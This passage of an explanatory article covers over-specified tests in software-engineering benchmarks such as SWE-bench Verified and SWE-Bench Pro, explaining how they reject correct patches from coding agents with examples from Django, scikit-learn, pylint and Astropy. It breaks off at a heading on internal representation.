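# Over-specified tests in software-engineering benchmarks: how they reject correct fixes and distort agent scores

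## How does a benchmark decide that a coding agent has fixed a bug?

An over-specified test in a software-engineering benchmark fails some correct solutions because it checks a detail the task description leaves open. These benchmarks measure coding agents, which are AI systems that can read a code base, edit its files and run programs in it with little human help. Each agent gets the same set of tasks, mostly bugs and feature requests that programmers once dealt with in real software, and its score is the share it completes. AI companies quote these scores when they release a model. A program produces the scores by running tests on the agents' code, and no person reads that code. The tests come from the programmers who made the original change.

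*SWE-bench* (Jimenez, Yang and colleagues, 2023) introduced a procedure for deciding whether a coding agent has fixed a bug, which later benchmarks follow with some changes.

### From a bug report to a benchmark task

SymPy is a Python library for symbolic algebra. Its `kernS` function turns text into a SymPy expression, and a user found that it crashed on `(2*x)/(x-1)`. The user opened an *issue*, a public ticket on the code-hosting site GitHub, with a few lines of code that reproduced the crash. The error was an `UnboundLocalError`, which means the function tried to read a variable, in this case `kern`, before it had a value.

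A contributor fixed the function and submitted the fix as a *pull request*, a set of proposed changes that a project's maintainers review before merging them into the code. The pull request also added a line to SymPy's tests: `assert kernS("(2*x)/(x-1)") == 2*x/(x-1)`. This line calls the function on the text from the issue and checks that it returns the right expression.

To make a benchmark task from this history, a script splits the pull request in two. Changes to files with a word such as "test" in their path become the test patch, and all other changes become the reference fix, also called the gold patch. The task description consists of the issue's title and text, plus any comments posted on the issue before work on the pull request began. Jimenez and colleagues chose that cut-off to avoid giving away the solution. The description also leaves out the discussion inside the pull request,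 where contributors and maintainers may settle details missing from the issue.

The last part of the task is the repository, restored to the commit (the saved version) from which the pull request started. The agent receives this old code and the issue text, but not the reference fix or the test patch. Epoch AI, a research organization, likens this to what a repository maintainer would see, although a maintainer can ask for clarification if the issue is unclear.

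Jimenez and colleagues collected about 90,000 pull requests from 12 popular Python projects and kept the merged ones that resolved an issue and changed a test file. For each, they installed the project and ran the tests from the changed test files before and after applying the reference fix. They discarded tasks where the project would not install or no test went from failing to passing, which left 2,294 tasks.

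The two runs also give each test its role:

- *Evaluation tests* fail on the old code and pass with the reference fix. SWE-bench labels them FAIL_TO_PASS. In the SymPy task, the new line makes its test function fail at first, because `kernS` crashes, and pass after the repair.
- *Existing-behavior tests* pass in both runs. SWE-bench labels them PASS_TO_PASS, and they guard the rest of the code against damage.

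The benchmark excludes tests that fail in both runs and tests that the reference fix breaks. Tasks have a median of one evaluation test and 51 existing-behavior tests. The average number of evaluation tests is 9.1, and one task has 1,633. All of these tests come from files that the pull request touched, so a patch could break something covered by another test file without affecting the result.

The checks on a task therefore establish that its tests fail on the broken code and pass on one particular repair. They do not include running the tests on a different correct repair. Jimenez and colleagues foresaw part of the problem: if a test calls a function that the reference fix introduced and the issue never names, even a skilled developer has little chance of passing. They tried to remove such tasks by discarding any whose first run produced the errors Python typically raises for a missing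 name. That filter cannot catch a test that requires a specific error message or return value.

### How the harness grades a patch

The agent's answer is a patch, a text file that lists which lines to remove from the code and which to add. It can be very small. The sample answer in SWE-bench's *Evaluation Guide* changes one line of SymPy so that a function catches one more type of error.

A program called the harness grades each patch. As Jimenez and colleagues describe it, the harness restores the repository to its old state, installs it, applies the test patch and then the agent's patch, and runs the test files. It reads the output to see which tests passed, then compares these results with the task's lists of evaluation tests and existing-behavior tests. Current versions do this inside a Docker container, an isolated environment that behaves the same way on different computers. SWE-bench's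 *Evaluation Harness Reference* also describes an option to submit the reference fix in place of an agent's patch, which lets users check that the setup works.

An agent could repair `kernS` by giving `kern` a value at the top of the function, or by rearranging the code so that the faulty line runs only when `kern` already has one. Either repair passes the test as long as the function returns the right expression. OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) presents this task as a good example. A developer who reviewed it for OpenAI gave both the issue and the test the best possible rating, and noted that the test uses exactly the input from the issue.

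A patch resolves a task only if it passes every evaluation test and every existing-behavior test. If a test is missing from the output, the harness counts it as failed. A patch scores zero if it still cannot be applied to the code after one automatic attempt to repair its formatting.

Such a strict rule helps catch patches that fix the reported bug but break something else. *FC-SWE* (2026), a paper on training coding agents, compares two patches for a bug in Django, a Python web framework. The bug resembles the one in SymPy. When a setting that limits the number of processing passes is zero, a loop never runs, and the code then reads a flag that only the loop would have set. One agent moved the line that sets the flag above the loop. The other set the flag above the loop but also kept the original line inside it, because the flag has to be reset on each pass. Both patches pass the one evaluation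 test, so a grader that checked only for the reported crash would have scored them the same, but the first patch breaks 30 tests of existing behavior and the second breaks none.

The harness gives no partial credit, so a patch that fails one test scores zero, the same as a patch that fails 30. A patch that repairs the bug and leaves everything else intact scores zero if a single evaluation test requires, for example, different wording in an error message. In Python, one failed check fails the whole test function, so one line of test code can decide the task.

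The headline score is the resolve rate:

resolve rate = tasks resolved ÷ all tasks in the benchmark

On a benchmark of 500 tasks, each task is worth 0.2 percentage points. If the tests for ten tasks reject an agent's correct patches, the agent's score is two points too low.

### Two meanings of "regression test"

The literature on these benchmarks uses the phrase "regression test" in two ways, and they are nearly opposite.

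A regression is the return of an old bug or the loss of something that used to work. Developers often add a regression test together with a fix. The page *Writing Tests* in SymPy's contributor guide defines regression tests as those that would fail before a bug fix but now pass, and suggests using the code example from the issue as the test. The contributor who fixed `kernS` did this. SymPy's wiki page *Writing tests* recommends the practice because nobody can then reintroduce the bug without making the test fail.

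Benchmark papers, including OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) and *FC-SWE*, often use "regression tests" for existing-behavior tests, which passed both before and after the fix. The same test can fit both this usage and the developers' usage at different times. The new `kernS` test was a regression test in the developers' sense when the SymPy maintainers merged the repair. In the benchmark task built from that pull request, it is an evaluation test. In a task built from a later change to the same test file, it would normally be an existing-behavior test.

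Most over-specified tests were written for the fix. Tests of existing behavior also constrain a fix, but the old code already passed them, and most of them are in the repository that the agent receives, so the agent can read and run them before it submits anything. It cannot read or run the tests that came with the fix.

In *Spec-Test Coverage Gap*, Aggarwal and Hu (2026) asked two language models to identify tasks with over-specified tests in SWE-bench Verified, a 500-task selection from SWE-bench. They then examined the failed patches of the 30 best agents on its public leaderboard. On tasks that both models identified, 90% of 2,434 failed patches failed evaluation tests but no existing-behavior tests, compared with 51% of 812 on tasks that neither model identified. Agents that failed the suspect tasks had therefore usually left the rest of the code working. The comparison cannot show how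 often existing-behavior tests are over-specified, because the models rated only evaluation tests.

### The three benchmarks

Most of the evidence on over-specified tests comes from three benchmarks.

**SWE-bench** (2023) is the original set of 2,294 tasks. On average, the issue is 195 words long, the code base has 438,000 lines, and the reference fix changes about 33 lines. The best model in the original evaluation, Claude 2, resolved 1.96% of the tasks with a simple search tool to find relevant files.

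**SWE-bench Verified** (2024) is a subset of SWE-bench that OpenAI selected with the benchmark's creators. OpenAI had 93 software developers review 1,699 of the original tasks for unclear issues and for tests that might reject valid solutions. Three developers rated each task, and OpenAI removed it if any of them raised a serious objection. The final 500 tasks came from the remainder, with their tests unchanged. Verified scores became standard in announcements of new models. The best score had reached 80.9% by February 2026, when OpenAI stopped reporting results on the benchmark, citing flawed tests and signs that models had seen the solutions in training.

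In **SWE-Bench Pro**, from the company Scale AI, Deng, Da and colleagues (2025) set out to build harder tasks that models were less likely to have seen in training. The benchmark has 1,865 tasks from 41 repositories, of which 731 tasks from 11 repositories are public. The reference fixes average 107 lines across four files, and the code includes Go, JavaScript and TypeScript as well as Python. The researchers took pairs of consecutive commits and split each into a test patch and a reference fix, much as SWE-bench does with pull requests. Human writers then prepared the task descriptions, adding requirements and, where needed, the names that the tests use. Reviewers also removed tests they judged irrelevant or too broad.

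Pro grades fixes the same way, with one set of tests for the requested change and another for existing behavior. According to OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, the pass rate of leading models on the public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. OpenAI recommended Pro as the replacement for Verified in February 2026 but withdrew the recommendation in July after an audit found many faulty tasks in Pro too.

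### Two ways a verdict can be wrong

A test-based grader can pass a patch that does not properly fix the problem. This is called a *wrong acceptance*. *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?* (Wang, Pradel and Liu, 2025) gives an example from SymPy. The issue reports that creating a point in the plane crashes in one mode with an error about imaginary coordinates. A patch from the coding agent CodeStory passes all the required tests, but the patched code fails to raise the error when a coordinate really is complex. The tests don't cover that case. Tests with such gaps are called *weak tests*, and they raise agents' scores.

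The opposite mistake is a *wrong rejection*, in which the grader fails a correct patch. Suppose the contributor who fixed `kernS` had also moved part of the function into a new helper and written a test that calls the helper by name. An agent that fixed the crash without creating that helper would have failed, even though SymPy users would have noticed no difference between the two fixes. Over-specified tests cause wrong rejections, which lower agents' scores.

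The same set of tests can reject correct patches and accept incorrect ones, since it may require an arbitrary name and still not check an important input. Wrong acceptances are easier to prove. As Aggarwal and Hu point out, one incorrect patch that passes is enough to expose a weak test. When a patch fails, either the patch may be wrong or the test may be too strict. To find out which, someone has to compare the patch with what the issue asked for, and issues are written informally and can often be read in more than one way.

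## When does a test demand too much, and when is strictness right?

Deciding whether a test rejected a correct patch requires defining "correct." A patch is correct if it satisfies the specification and leaves the rest of the software working. The specification is everything the agent learns about the task before it starts. Let C be the set of correct patches and A the set of patches that pass the tests.

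- The tests are *over-specified* if some patch belongs to C but not to A (a wrong rejection).
- The tests are *weak* if some patch belongs to A but not to C (a wrong acceptance).

A small example shows both faults in a single test. Suppose an issue reports that a function called `unique` returns repeated values when it should return each value once. The only test is `assert unique([3, 1, 3]) == [3, 1]`, and three developers each submit a patch:

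| What the patch does | Result for `[3, 1, 3]` | Satisfies the issue (in C) | Passes the test (in A) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keeps values in order of first appearance | `[3, 1]` | yes | yes |
| Returns values in sorted order | `[1, 3]` | yes | no |
| Deletes one repeated value, then stops | `[3, 1]` | no | yes |

The issue doesn't specify an order, so the sorted version is correct, but it fails the test. The patch that deletes a single repeat passes, although it would still return a duplicate for `[3, 1, 3, 3]`.

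The two faults respond differently when someone adds tests. A patch has to pass every test, so A is the overlap of the sets that the individual tests accept:

A = A₁ ∩ A₂ ∩ … ∩ Aₙ

Adding a test can shrink A, the set of patches that pass, but never enlarge it. A check on `[3, 1, 3, 3]` would catch the incomplete patch, but the sorted version would still fail. One over-specified test therefore makes the whole suite reject correct fixes, however good the other tests are, while a gap in one test does no harm if another test covers it.

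Software-testing researchers have studied both faults for decades as properties of *test oracles*. A test oracle is a procedure that separates correct from incorrect behavior, a term William Howden introduced in 1978. In *The Oracle Problem in Software Testing*, Barr, Harman and colleagues compare real oracles with the ground truth, an imaginary oracle that always gives the right answer. An oracle is *sound* if everything it accepts is correct, and *complete* if it accepts everything that is correct. Their oracles evaluate the behavior of a single program, whereas a benchmark's tests evaluate patches, but the same distinction applies. Weak tests are unsound, and over-specified tests are incomplete. Barr and colleagues also say that an oracle cannot, in general, be both sound and complete, and that nobody knows the ground truth except in trivial cases. In these benchmarks, the ground truth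 is whether a patch belongs to C, and often the only written guide to C is a bug report.

### Which fixes count as correct

Read literally, the definition of C includes too many fixes to be useful. A version of `unique` that returned its values in a new random order on every call would not contradict the issue, but almost any test that checks the returned list would reject it. A workable definition has to leave out fixes that no sensible developer would write.

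Aggarwal and Hu use a thought experiment to decide whether a task's tests are over-specified. They imagine competent developers who work in the repository and have read the specification, but haven't seen the tests or the original fix. Each developer writes a correct fix. If any of these fixes would fail the evaluation tests, the tests are over-specified; otherwise, the task is fine.

Only reasonable fixes count, meaning those a competent developer could plausibly write from the specification. This excludes contrived fixes like the random order, fixes that ignore part of the specification, and fixes that handle the exact example in the issue but leave the same bug for closely related inputs. A test may therefore use inputs the issue doesn't list. But an issue can mention a function without specifying every value, order or name that a test might check on it.

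The definition now depends on human judgment about what is reasonable. Barr and colleagues allow that a person's verdict can be treated as the ground truth, although this makes correctness subjective. The developers who screened tasks for SWE-bench Verified in 2024 made the same kind of judgment. Following OpenAI's *SWE-bench Annotation Instructions*, they considered whether all reasonable solutions to the issue should pass. The instructions also list common reasons a reasonable solution might fail, such as a function name or an error message that first appears in the reference fix.

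### A four-point scale

Aggarwal and Hu turn their question into a score that they call the Spec-Test Coverage Gap. Their instructions to the language models that apply the scale include an invented example for each score:

| Score | What the evaluation tests check | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 1, directly specified | The behavior the specification describes, almost word for word | Issue: `q.clear()` leaves items in a queue. Test: the queue is empty after `q.clear()`. |
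| 2, reasonably specified | Also things that a careful reader would infer | Issue: `round_half(2.5)` returns 2.0 instead of 3.0. Test: also expects -3.0 for -2.5. |
| 3, mildly over-specified | Visible behavior, but only one of several valid choices | Issue: an unknown export format should give a clear error, not a `KeyError`. Test: expects the exact message `Unsupported format: 'xls'`. |
| 4, significantly over-specified | How the author wrote the fix | Issue: saving a user with an emoji in the name crashes. Test: calls the private function `_normalize_name()` and expects `?` in place of the emoji. |

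Scores of 1 and 2 mean that every reasonable correct fix passes, and scores of 3 and 4 mean that at least one fails. The strictest check in the evaluation tests sets the score for the whole task, because a fix must pass every check. To choose between 2 and 3, the rater asks whether the tested detail is the only reasonable choice or one of several. The score is 3 if that detail is behavior a user of the software could observe, and 4 if it is internal, such as a private function, an intermediate value or a name that the fix would have to invent.

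A higher score doesn't always mean that more correct fixes fail. A test of an error message's exact wording can score 3 and reject nearly every fix, because the same message can be worded in many ways. A test that calls an existing private function scores 4 but does no harm if most developers would make the repair inside that function. Aggarwal and Hu keep the two scores separate because they may call for different repairs.

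The scale in OpenAI's 2024 screening comes closer to counting the rejected fixes. Reviewers gave a 0 if the tests covered all possible solutions, a 1 if the tests might miss some unusual ones, and a 2 if the tests might miss perfectly reasonable ones. They gave a 3 if the tests were too narrow or too broad, or checked for something other than what the issue was about.

### Separating faults in the test from faults in the description

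The export example can illustrate four faults that are easy to confuse. The fix requested in the issue is a clear error instead of a `KeyError` when the user names an unknown format.

A *narrow test* enforces one way of doing the requested work, so it fails developers who did the work another way. It might require one exact message or a helper function called `check_format`. A *wide test* checks work that nobody requested, for instance that the exporter now also accepts format names in capital letters. A developer who did everything requested can still fail it. Both kinds are over-specified, and Aggarwal and Hu's scale has no separate place for wide tests because a correct fix can fail either kind.

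The terms come from OpenAI's February 2026 audit of SWE-bench Verified. In its July audit of SWE-Bench Pro, OpenAI renamed narrow tests "overly strict tests" and wide tests "underspecified prompts", a label that puts the fault in the task description instead of the test. Either label is defensible, because whether a test is over-specified depends on the description as much as on the test. The same test becomes fair once the description mentions capital letters.

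A *vague description* is a separate problem. If the issue stated only that export errors are confusing, one developer might reword the message, another might list the supported formats, and a third might check the format earlier. A test written for one of these fixes would reject the other two, but a test could also accept all of them, so a vague description doesn't by itself cause valid fixes to be rejected. Clear descriptions can also come with over-specified tests. OpenAI had its reviewers rate the clarity of the issue and the scope of the tests separately. From those ratings, Aggarwal and Hu collected 112 SWE-bench tasks on which all three reviewers found the issue clear and the tests likely to reject valid fixes.

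The last fault is a *contradiction*, where the tests require something that conflicts with the description. In one SWE-Bench Pro task that OpenAI describes, the instructions show a line of text with one leading space, but the hidden tests require two. C and A then have no patch in common. The reference fix passes the tests, so it must violate the description, and an agent can pass only by doing the same. With an ordinary over-specified test, an agent that follows the description might still pass by luck or by sharing the original author's habits.

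The engineers who reviewed Pro for OpenAI often gave a single task several labels, because it was broken in more than one way or fell between categories.

### Where the definition is hard to apply

An issue might require that a function reject a negative number of copies, and the test might accept only Python's `ValueError` even though the issue names no error type. Aggarwal and Hu score this as 2, because `ValueError` is the standard exception for an argument with an unacceptable value and a careful reader would infer it. The right score is less clear in a project that defines its own exception classes and uses them for some bad arguments but not others. A developer there could reasonably pick either kind of exception, but the test would accept only one.

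A test that requires the exact text of an error message can be fair if the existing code sets the pattern. Nobody could guess `Unsupported format: 'xls'` from the issue alone, but if every other error in that module reads `Unsupported encoding: 'abc'` or `Unsupported color: 'xyz'`, a developer who looked at the neighboring code would copy the pattern. Aggarwal and Hu count a detail as settled if convention or existing code settles it. However, their raters see only the specification and the test patch, so they can miss a convention that would excuse a strict test. Aggarwal and Hu acknowledge that the missing context can produce errors in both directions. For its July audit, OpenAI gave its AI investigators the whole repository so that they could distinguish ambiguity that nearby code resolves from details that no one could infer.

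A third difficulty arises when a test requires a choice that nearly everyone would make. Most programmers who removed duplicates from a list would probably keep the original order, so most would pass the test of `unique`. Aggarwal and Hu still score such a test 3 or 4, because under their rule it is enough that one reasonable fix fails, even if the rater expects most developers' fixes to pass. On OpenAI's 2024 scale, the same test might get a 1 if the reviewer considered sorting unusual.

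This case came up when Aggarwal and Hu tried their method on 94 tasks that human reviewers had cleared and nearly all leading agents solved. The models flagged four of them, and each flag identified a real choice that the specification left open, such as the order of a de-duplicated list. Aggarwal and Hu count these flags as errors because agents almost always pass the tasks, but the flags are arguably correct under the formal definition.

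The disagreement disappears once the existence of rejected fixes is kept apart from their frequency. The definition asks only whether any reasonable fix lies in C and outside A. The damage to scores depends on how often agents write one:

share of correct patches rejected = P(patch in C but not in A) ÷ P(patch in C)

A test is over-specified if it requires `unique` to keep the original order when the task doesn't. If 19 out of 20 correct patches keep that order anyway, the test rejects 5% of correct patches. A test that requires an arbitrary helper name could reject nearly all of them. The number of over-specified tasks therefore isn't enough to work out how many points agents lose.

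Even the scale's examples are debatable. In the example for a score of 2, -3.0 is given as the only reasonable result for `round_half(-2.5)`, since 2.5 should become 3.0. That is true if halves round away from zero, but another common convention, used by JavaScript's `Math.round`, rounds halves up and turns -2.5 into -2.0. A developer who chose that convention would satisfy the issue as quoted and fail the test. Reasonable raters will disagree about some tasks near the boundary between 2 and 3, so any estimate of how many tasks are over-specified is uncertain too.

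### How software testers met the same problem

Programmers ran into over-specified tests long before anyone used tests to grade AI. Early testing tools recorded a person's clicks in a program and replayed them later, and the recordings often failed for trivial reasons, such as a small change to the screen layout. Testers called these *fragile tests*. They could break when the program's behavior, its interface, the stored data, or surroundings such as the system clock changed. The type closest to the benchmark problem is *Interface Sensitivity* in the Test Smell Catalog, where a test no longer compiles or runs because part of the interface it uses has changed. A benchmark test that imports a helper by name fails this way when an agent's patch has no helper with that name.

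In its chapter on unit testing, *Software Engineering at Google* calls a test brittle if it fails after an unrelated change that introduces no real bug. The example is a small payment program. One version of the test calls the private function that saves a transaction and checks that the database contains the exact text `me,you,100`. If an engineer renames that function or stores the data in another format, the test fails, although no customer could notice the change. The better version gives one account 150 and another 20, transfers 100 through the public function, and checks that the balances are 50 and 120, so any program that moves money correctly passes.

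The Google Testing Blog (2013) advised Google's engineers to test behavior, not implementation. If a code change makes no difference to users, a test's setup may have to change, but the test itself usually should not. The blog's *Testing on the Toilet* (2015) recommended testing public functions instead of the classes behind them. It warned that tests of internals can also give false confidence, because code that passes them may still fail when a user reaches it through the public function.

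Eagle (2015), in *Testing on the Toilet*, used the term *change-detector tests* for an extreme case. In the example, a function passes a piece of work to one component and then to another. The test replaces both components with mocks, which are stand-ins that record how other code calls them, and checks that the calls arrive in order. It repeats the function's code in another form, so almost any edit to the function breaks it. One reader objected in a comment that in systems built from many services, checking the calls may be the fastest way to gain confidence in the code. Another replied that this confidence is misplaced because the test never runs the first component, so it would still pass if that component were completely broken.

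That reply describes a test that is both over-specified and weak, and Google's *Test Doubles*, another chapter of the book, gives an example. A program can sort numbers by quicksort or bubble sort, and a test with mocks checks that it called quicksort. The test fails if the program sorts the numbers correctly by bubble sort, and it can pass even if the numbers end up unsorted. A test that compares the output with `[1, 2, 3]` avoids both problems.

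Brittle tests do less damage inside a project than in a benchmark. When a test fails at a company, an engineer first has to find out whether the code or the test is at fault, as the Google chapter explains. If the test is wrong, the engineer loses some time repairing it. A benchmark harness records the patch as a failure without checking whether the test is at fault. Benchmark tests also have to handle a wider range of code, because they run on patches from many agents that never saw the original solution, while a project's tests mostly run on successive versions of one program.

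### Finding hidden assumptions by running the tests

The tool NonDex can show by experiment that code or a test assumes too much, at least where the documentation states exactly which behavior is left open. In *NonDex*, Gyori, Lambeth and colleagues call a specification *underdetermined* if different implementations may return different results for the same input. For example, the documentation for Java's `HashSet`, a collection without duplicates, doesn't guarantee the order in which elements are returned. Each version of Java tends to return them in the same order, though, so programmers write tests that expect it. The order changed between Java 7 and Java 8, and code that relied on it could break even though the new order was consistent with the documentation.

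NonDex runs a project's tests normally, then reruns them several times while randomly varying behavior that the documentation leaves unspecified, such as the order of elements in each `HashSet`. If a test passes in the normal run and fails in a shuffled one, either the test or the code it checks probably relies on behavior that Java doesn't guarantee. To find the cause, the tool narrows down the calls by turning off shuffling for half of them at a time, usually until one remains.

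*Detecting Assumptions on Deterministic Implementations of Non-deterministic Specifications* (Shi, Gyori and colleagues, 2016) reports that the method found 60 such tests in 21 of 195 open-source projects, and 110 in 34 of 72 student homework submissions. With a later version, Gyori and colleagues found 21 more in eight projects. They sent 13 corrections to four projects, whose developers accepted all but one, evidently agreeing that the assumptions were mistakes.

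NonDex works because Java's documentation already describes the permitted alternatives. The researchers identified 41 functions in it whose results may vary, and the tool can produce the variations automatically. GitHub issues don't list permitted alternatives. A crash report, for example, doesn't say that the error message may have any wording or that the results may come in any order. To run a comparable experiment on a benchmark task, a person or a language model must first work out the alternatives.

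### The case for exact checks

There are also good arguments for exact tests. One is Hyrum's law, a rule of thumb that once a system has enough users, somebody will depend on each of its observable behaviors, whatever the documentation promises. A script may search a program's output for a particular error message, or a web page may rely on results arriving in a certain order. If maintainers change either, they break somebody's work. The NonDex results are evidence for the law. Of the 75 failures that Gyori and colleagues traced, 73 came from code that relied on the order of a class's fields or of the entries in a hash map, which Java doesn't guarantee.

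Some outputs are contracts with the programs that read them. If a program writes files that other programs read, a missing comma is a bug. The same is true of network messages and of command-line output that scripts process. An extra space may be harmless in a sentence meant for people but break a data format. Google warns about brittle tests, but it also describes tests of public functions as explicit contracts, because a change that breaks such a test would probably break users' code too.

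Maintainers may also want to freeze details. If they have translated an error message into several languages or quoted it in a manual, an exact test stops anyone from changing it by accident. Some teams write the tests before the code and use them as the specification. An exact value in a test is then the project's official decision, and developers can read the test to find it.

Exact checks are also easy to write, and they catch mistakes their authors didn't anticipate. A comparison with the full expected output fails if any line is missing or any digit is wrong. A looser check catches only the mistakes its author thought to look for, so loosening a test can let wrong patches through.

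These arguments support some of a benchmark's tests better than others. Hyrum's law applies to behavior that users already have, which is mainly what existing-behavior tests check. An agent can observe that behavior in the code it receives, so it is fair to require the agent to preserve it. Evaluation tests often check something new, such as an error message added by the fix. No user depends on that message yet, and any clear wording would have served the project equally well at the time. The argument from contracts does apply to new behavior, but a contract is written down somewhere, and a test that enforces it is fair to an agent that can read it.

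Good developers learn what a project's maintainers prefer, and a benchmark can reasonably reward agents for doing the same when the repository shows those preferences, as with a consistent pattern of error messages. But a test demands too much when it requires an arbitrary choice that the original author made while writing the fix, because even a skilled developer could not infer that choice.

Whether a strict test is fair depends on its use. OpenAI observes that the tests in a pull request serve to validate one specific change, and for that purpose they can be as exact as the maintainers like. Suppose a maintainer writes the message `Unsupported format: 'xls'` and a test that requires those words. The test is sound within the project, because a developer who later edits the message will see the test fail, read it, and either restore the wording or deliberately change both. In a benchmark,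 however, an agent that has never seen the test might write `Cannot export to 'xls'. Choose csv or json.` The agent would score zero, even though its message is arguably more helpful.

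## Which details do these tests demand?

In the real benchmark tasks below, the tests require specific choices made by the original author, so correct patches that choose differently fail. Most of the tasks are from SWE-bench Verified. Each name combines a software project with the number of the pull request that fixed the bug, so django-16667 comes from Django's pull request 16667.

The test program loads a test file, imports the functions named at the top, and runs the test functions one at a time. Each test function calls the patched code and compares the result with an expected value, usually with Python's `==`. A correct patch may therefore fail during the import, before any test starts. It may also fail during a test, either because the code raises an error on an input its author had no reason to expect or because the result doesn't match the expected value.

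### Exact messages

scikit-learn is a Python library for machine learning. Its `TfidfVectorizer` turns documents into tables of word weights, and the `transform` method accepts an argument called `copy`. In the issue behind scikit-learn-14520, a user pointed out that the method ignores this argument and always behaves as if it were `False`. The user then asked whether there was an explanation, without proposing a change.

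The maintainers decided to phase out the `copy` argument, although an obvious alternative was to make it work by passing on the user's value. Their test calls `transform` with `copy=True` and requires a `DeprecationWarning`, Python's standard warning for features that will be removed. The warning must include the words "'copy' param is unused and has been deprecated since version 0.22", followed by a sentence announcing the removal in version 0.24. OpenAI reprinted the test in 2024 to show why SWE-bench needed screening.

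The test uses `pytest.warns`, which records the warnings a block of code issues and searches their text for a pattern. The test allows extra words before or after the pattern, but fails if a word inside it is different. If a patch makes `copy` work, the code issues no warning, so the test fails. A patch that issues the warning `The copy argument has no effect and will disappear in 0.24` also fails, even though users learn everything they need to know from it.

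A careful engineer could have worked out part of this. The vectorizer builds a new table from the documents, so copying that table doesn't protect any of the user's data, and phasing out the argument makes sense. scikit-learn usually keeps a deprecated feature for two releases, which explains the version numbers. But according to OpenAI, the maintainers settled on the wording in a pull request discussion that the agent cannot see. OpenAI considered the task nearly impossible.

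Astropy is a library for astronomers, and its `TimeSeries` tables must begin with certain required columns. The issue in astropy-13033 requests an error that tells users which of these columns are missing, but doesn't specify the wording. *PAIChecker* (Wang, Xu and He, 2026), a study of mismatches between issues and pull requests, reports that the test requires one exact string. It begins "TimeSeries object is invalid", then gives `['time', 'a']` as the expected first columns and `['time', 'b']` as the columns found.

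A patch with the message `Required column 'a' is missing` would fail, although it answers the request more directly than the official message, which leaves users to compare two lists and find the difference. The agent had access to some of the official wording, because the old code raised a misleading error that began the same way. An engineer who edited that error instead of replacing it would have kept the opening, but would also have had to print both lists in full, with Python's brackets and quotation marks, to pass.

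### New names

Pylint, which checks Python code for mistakes, comes with a tool called pyreverse that draws diagrams of a program's classes. In the issue behind pylint-4551, a user reported that pyreverse ignores type hints, which are optional notes on what kind of value a variable holds. For an argument written as `a: str = None`, the user wanted the diagram to show something like `a : String`.

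The pull request added a function called `get_annotation` to one of pyreverse's files, and the new version of the test file imports it:

```python
from pylint.pyreverse.utils import get_annotation, get_visibility, infer_node
```

An agent could instead read the type hints in the code that collects each class's attributes, without adding a function called `get_annotation`. The diagrams would be correct, but the test file imports `get_annotation`, so Python raises an `ImportError` when the harness loads it. None of the tests in the file run, including any that check only the finished diagram. OpenAI found that many valid solutions fail this way.

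The import also affects how the benchmark classifies the tests. The old code doesn't contain `get_annotation`, so the test file also fails to load in the run before the reference fix. Every test in the file that passes after the fix therefore counts as having gone from failing to passing, which makes it an evaluation test even if it checks behavior that already worked. Jimenez and colleagues had tried to filter out tasks with this kind of error, but pylint-4551 passed both their filter and the human review for Verified.

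The name isn't hard to guess. It follows the pattern of `get_visibility`, a helper that pyreverse already had, and OpenAI accepts that some models might think of it. But the issue gives no reason to write a separate helper, and an engineer who wrote one might have called it `get_type_hint` or put it in a different file. To pass, the function would also have to take the arguments and return the values that the tests expect. The tests for django-14725 similarly depend on a new parameter, `edit_only`, that the issue doesn't explicitly require.

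### Arbitrary return values

Django's `SelectDateWidget` lets website visitors choose a date from separate menus for the year, month and day. In *SelectDateWidget can crash with OverflowError*, Slak reported that a visitor could crash a page by putting an enormous year, such as 1234567821345678, in its address. Python can't build a date from a number that large and raises an `OverflowError`, which the widget didn't catch. Slak explained the cause in detail but didn't say what the widget should return instead.

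The widget already had a way of dealing with impossible dates:

```python
try:
    date_value = datetime.date(int(y), int(m), int(d))
except ValueError:  # for example, February 31
    return "%s-%s-%s" % (y or 0, m or 0, d or 0)
```

For February 31, Python raises a `ValueError`. The widget then joins the submitted values with hyphens, using a zero for any value the visitor left blank. Django rejects the result as an invalid date, and the visitor sees an error message on the form.

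The smallest repair adds the new error to the existing handler and keeps the line below it:

```python
except (ValueError, OverflowError):
```

The reference fix leaves the old handler alone and adds another one below it:

```python
except OverflowError:
    return "0-0-0"
```

The test for django-16667 goes through a list of inputs and expected outputs, and the pull request added this entry:

```python
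((str(sys.maxsize + 1), "12", "1"), "0-0-0")
```

The input is the first of December in a year just above `sys.maxsize`, a very large number that Python uses as a limit. Both fixes prevent the crash:

| Fix | What the widget returns | Equal to `"0-0-0"` | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extend the existing handler | `"9223372036854775808-12-1"` | no | fails |
| Add a new handler (reference fix) | `"0-0-0"` | yes | passes |

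The extended handler fails only when the two strings are compared. A visitor to the website would see the same thing with either fix, because neither string is a valid date and the form rejects both. The menus also look the same when the form displays the rejected date again. Django's source code shows that the widget then matches only years that are four digits or a single zero. The 19-digit year doesn't match, so the widget selects nothing. `0-0-0` matches, but the widget treats each zero as a blank.

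*Repository-Grounded Rubrics for Execution-Free Evaluation of Coding Agents* (Gerek, Zahorulko and colleagues, 2026) examines the patches that 15 coding agents submitted for this task. Thirteen extended the existing handler, and none of the 15 passed.

The repository's history contains an argument for returning zeros. In an older ticket, *SelectDateWidget clears date and month if year is not selected*, tpazderka complained that the widget returned strings its own date pattern couldn't read, so visitors lost their choices. By that standard, `0-0-0` is better than a 19-digit year. But the same reasoning favors `0-12-1` even more, since it also fits the pattern and preserves the month and day, and that fix fails the test too.

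Gerek and colleagues also offer some evidence of what a careful reader of the code would expect. They had an AI agent explore the old repository and write a checklist for a correct fix, without seeing the reference fix. One item was that the widget should return its existing fallback string when a number is too large. Another AI model then graded the patches against the checklist. The nine patches that extended the handler and changed no other file scored 1.0, while the reference fix scored 0.773. Language models tend to make similar choices, so this doesn't prove that human engineers would have agreed. But the existing handler is also evidence for the fallback string, and nothing in the issue or the code suggests `0-0-0` specifically.

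### Order, shape and type of collection

A test can also reject a result that has the correct contents in a different arrangement. The invented test of `unique` rejects a sorted list because Python compares lists position by position. Python also treats the list `[3, 1]` as unequal to the tuple `(3, 1)`, another kind of sequence. In numerical libraries, the same three numbers can form a flat array or a table with three rows and one column.

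For the four flagged tasks that nearly all leading agents pass, the test requirements included a specific order for a de-duplicated list, a specific array shape, and a specific kind of internal collection. Aggarwal and Hu don't name the tasks. An engineer could probably infer the shape or the collection, since neighboring functions often show which one a project prefers.

### Internal representation

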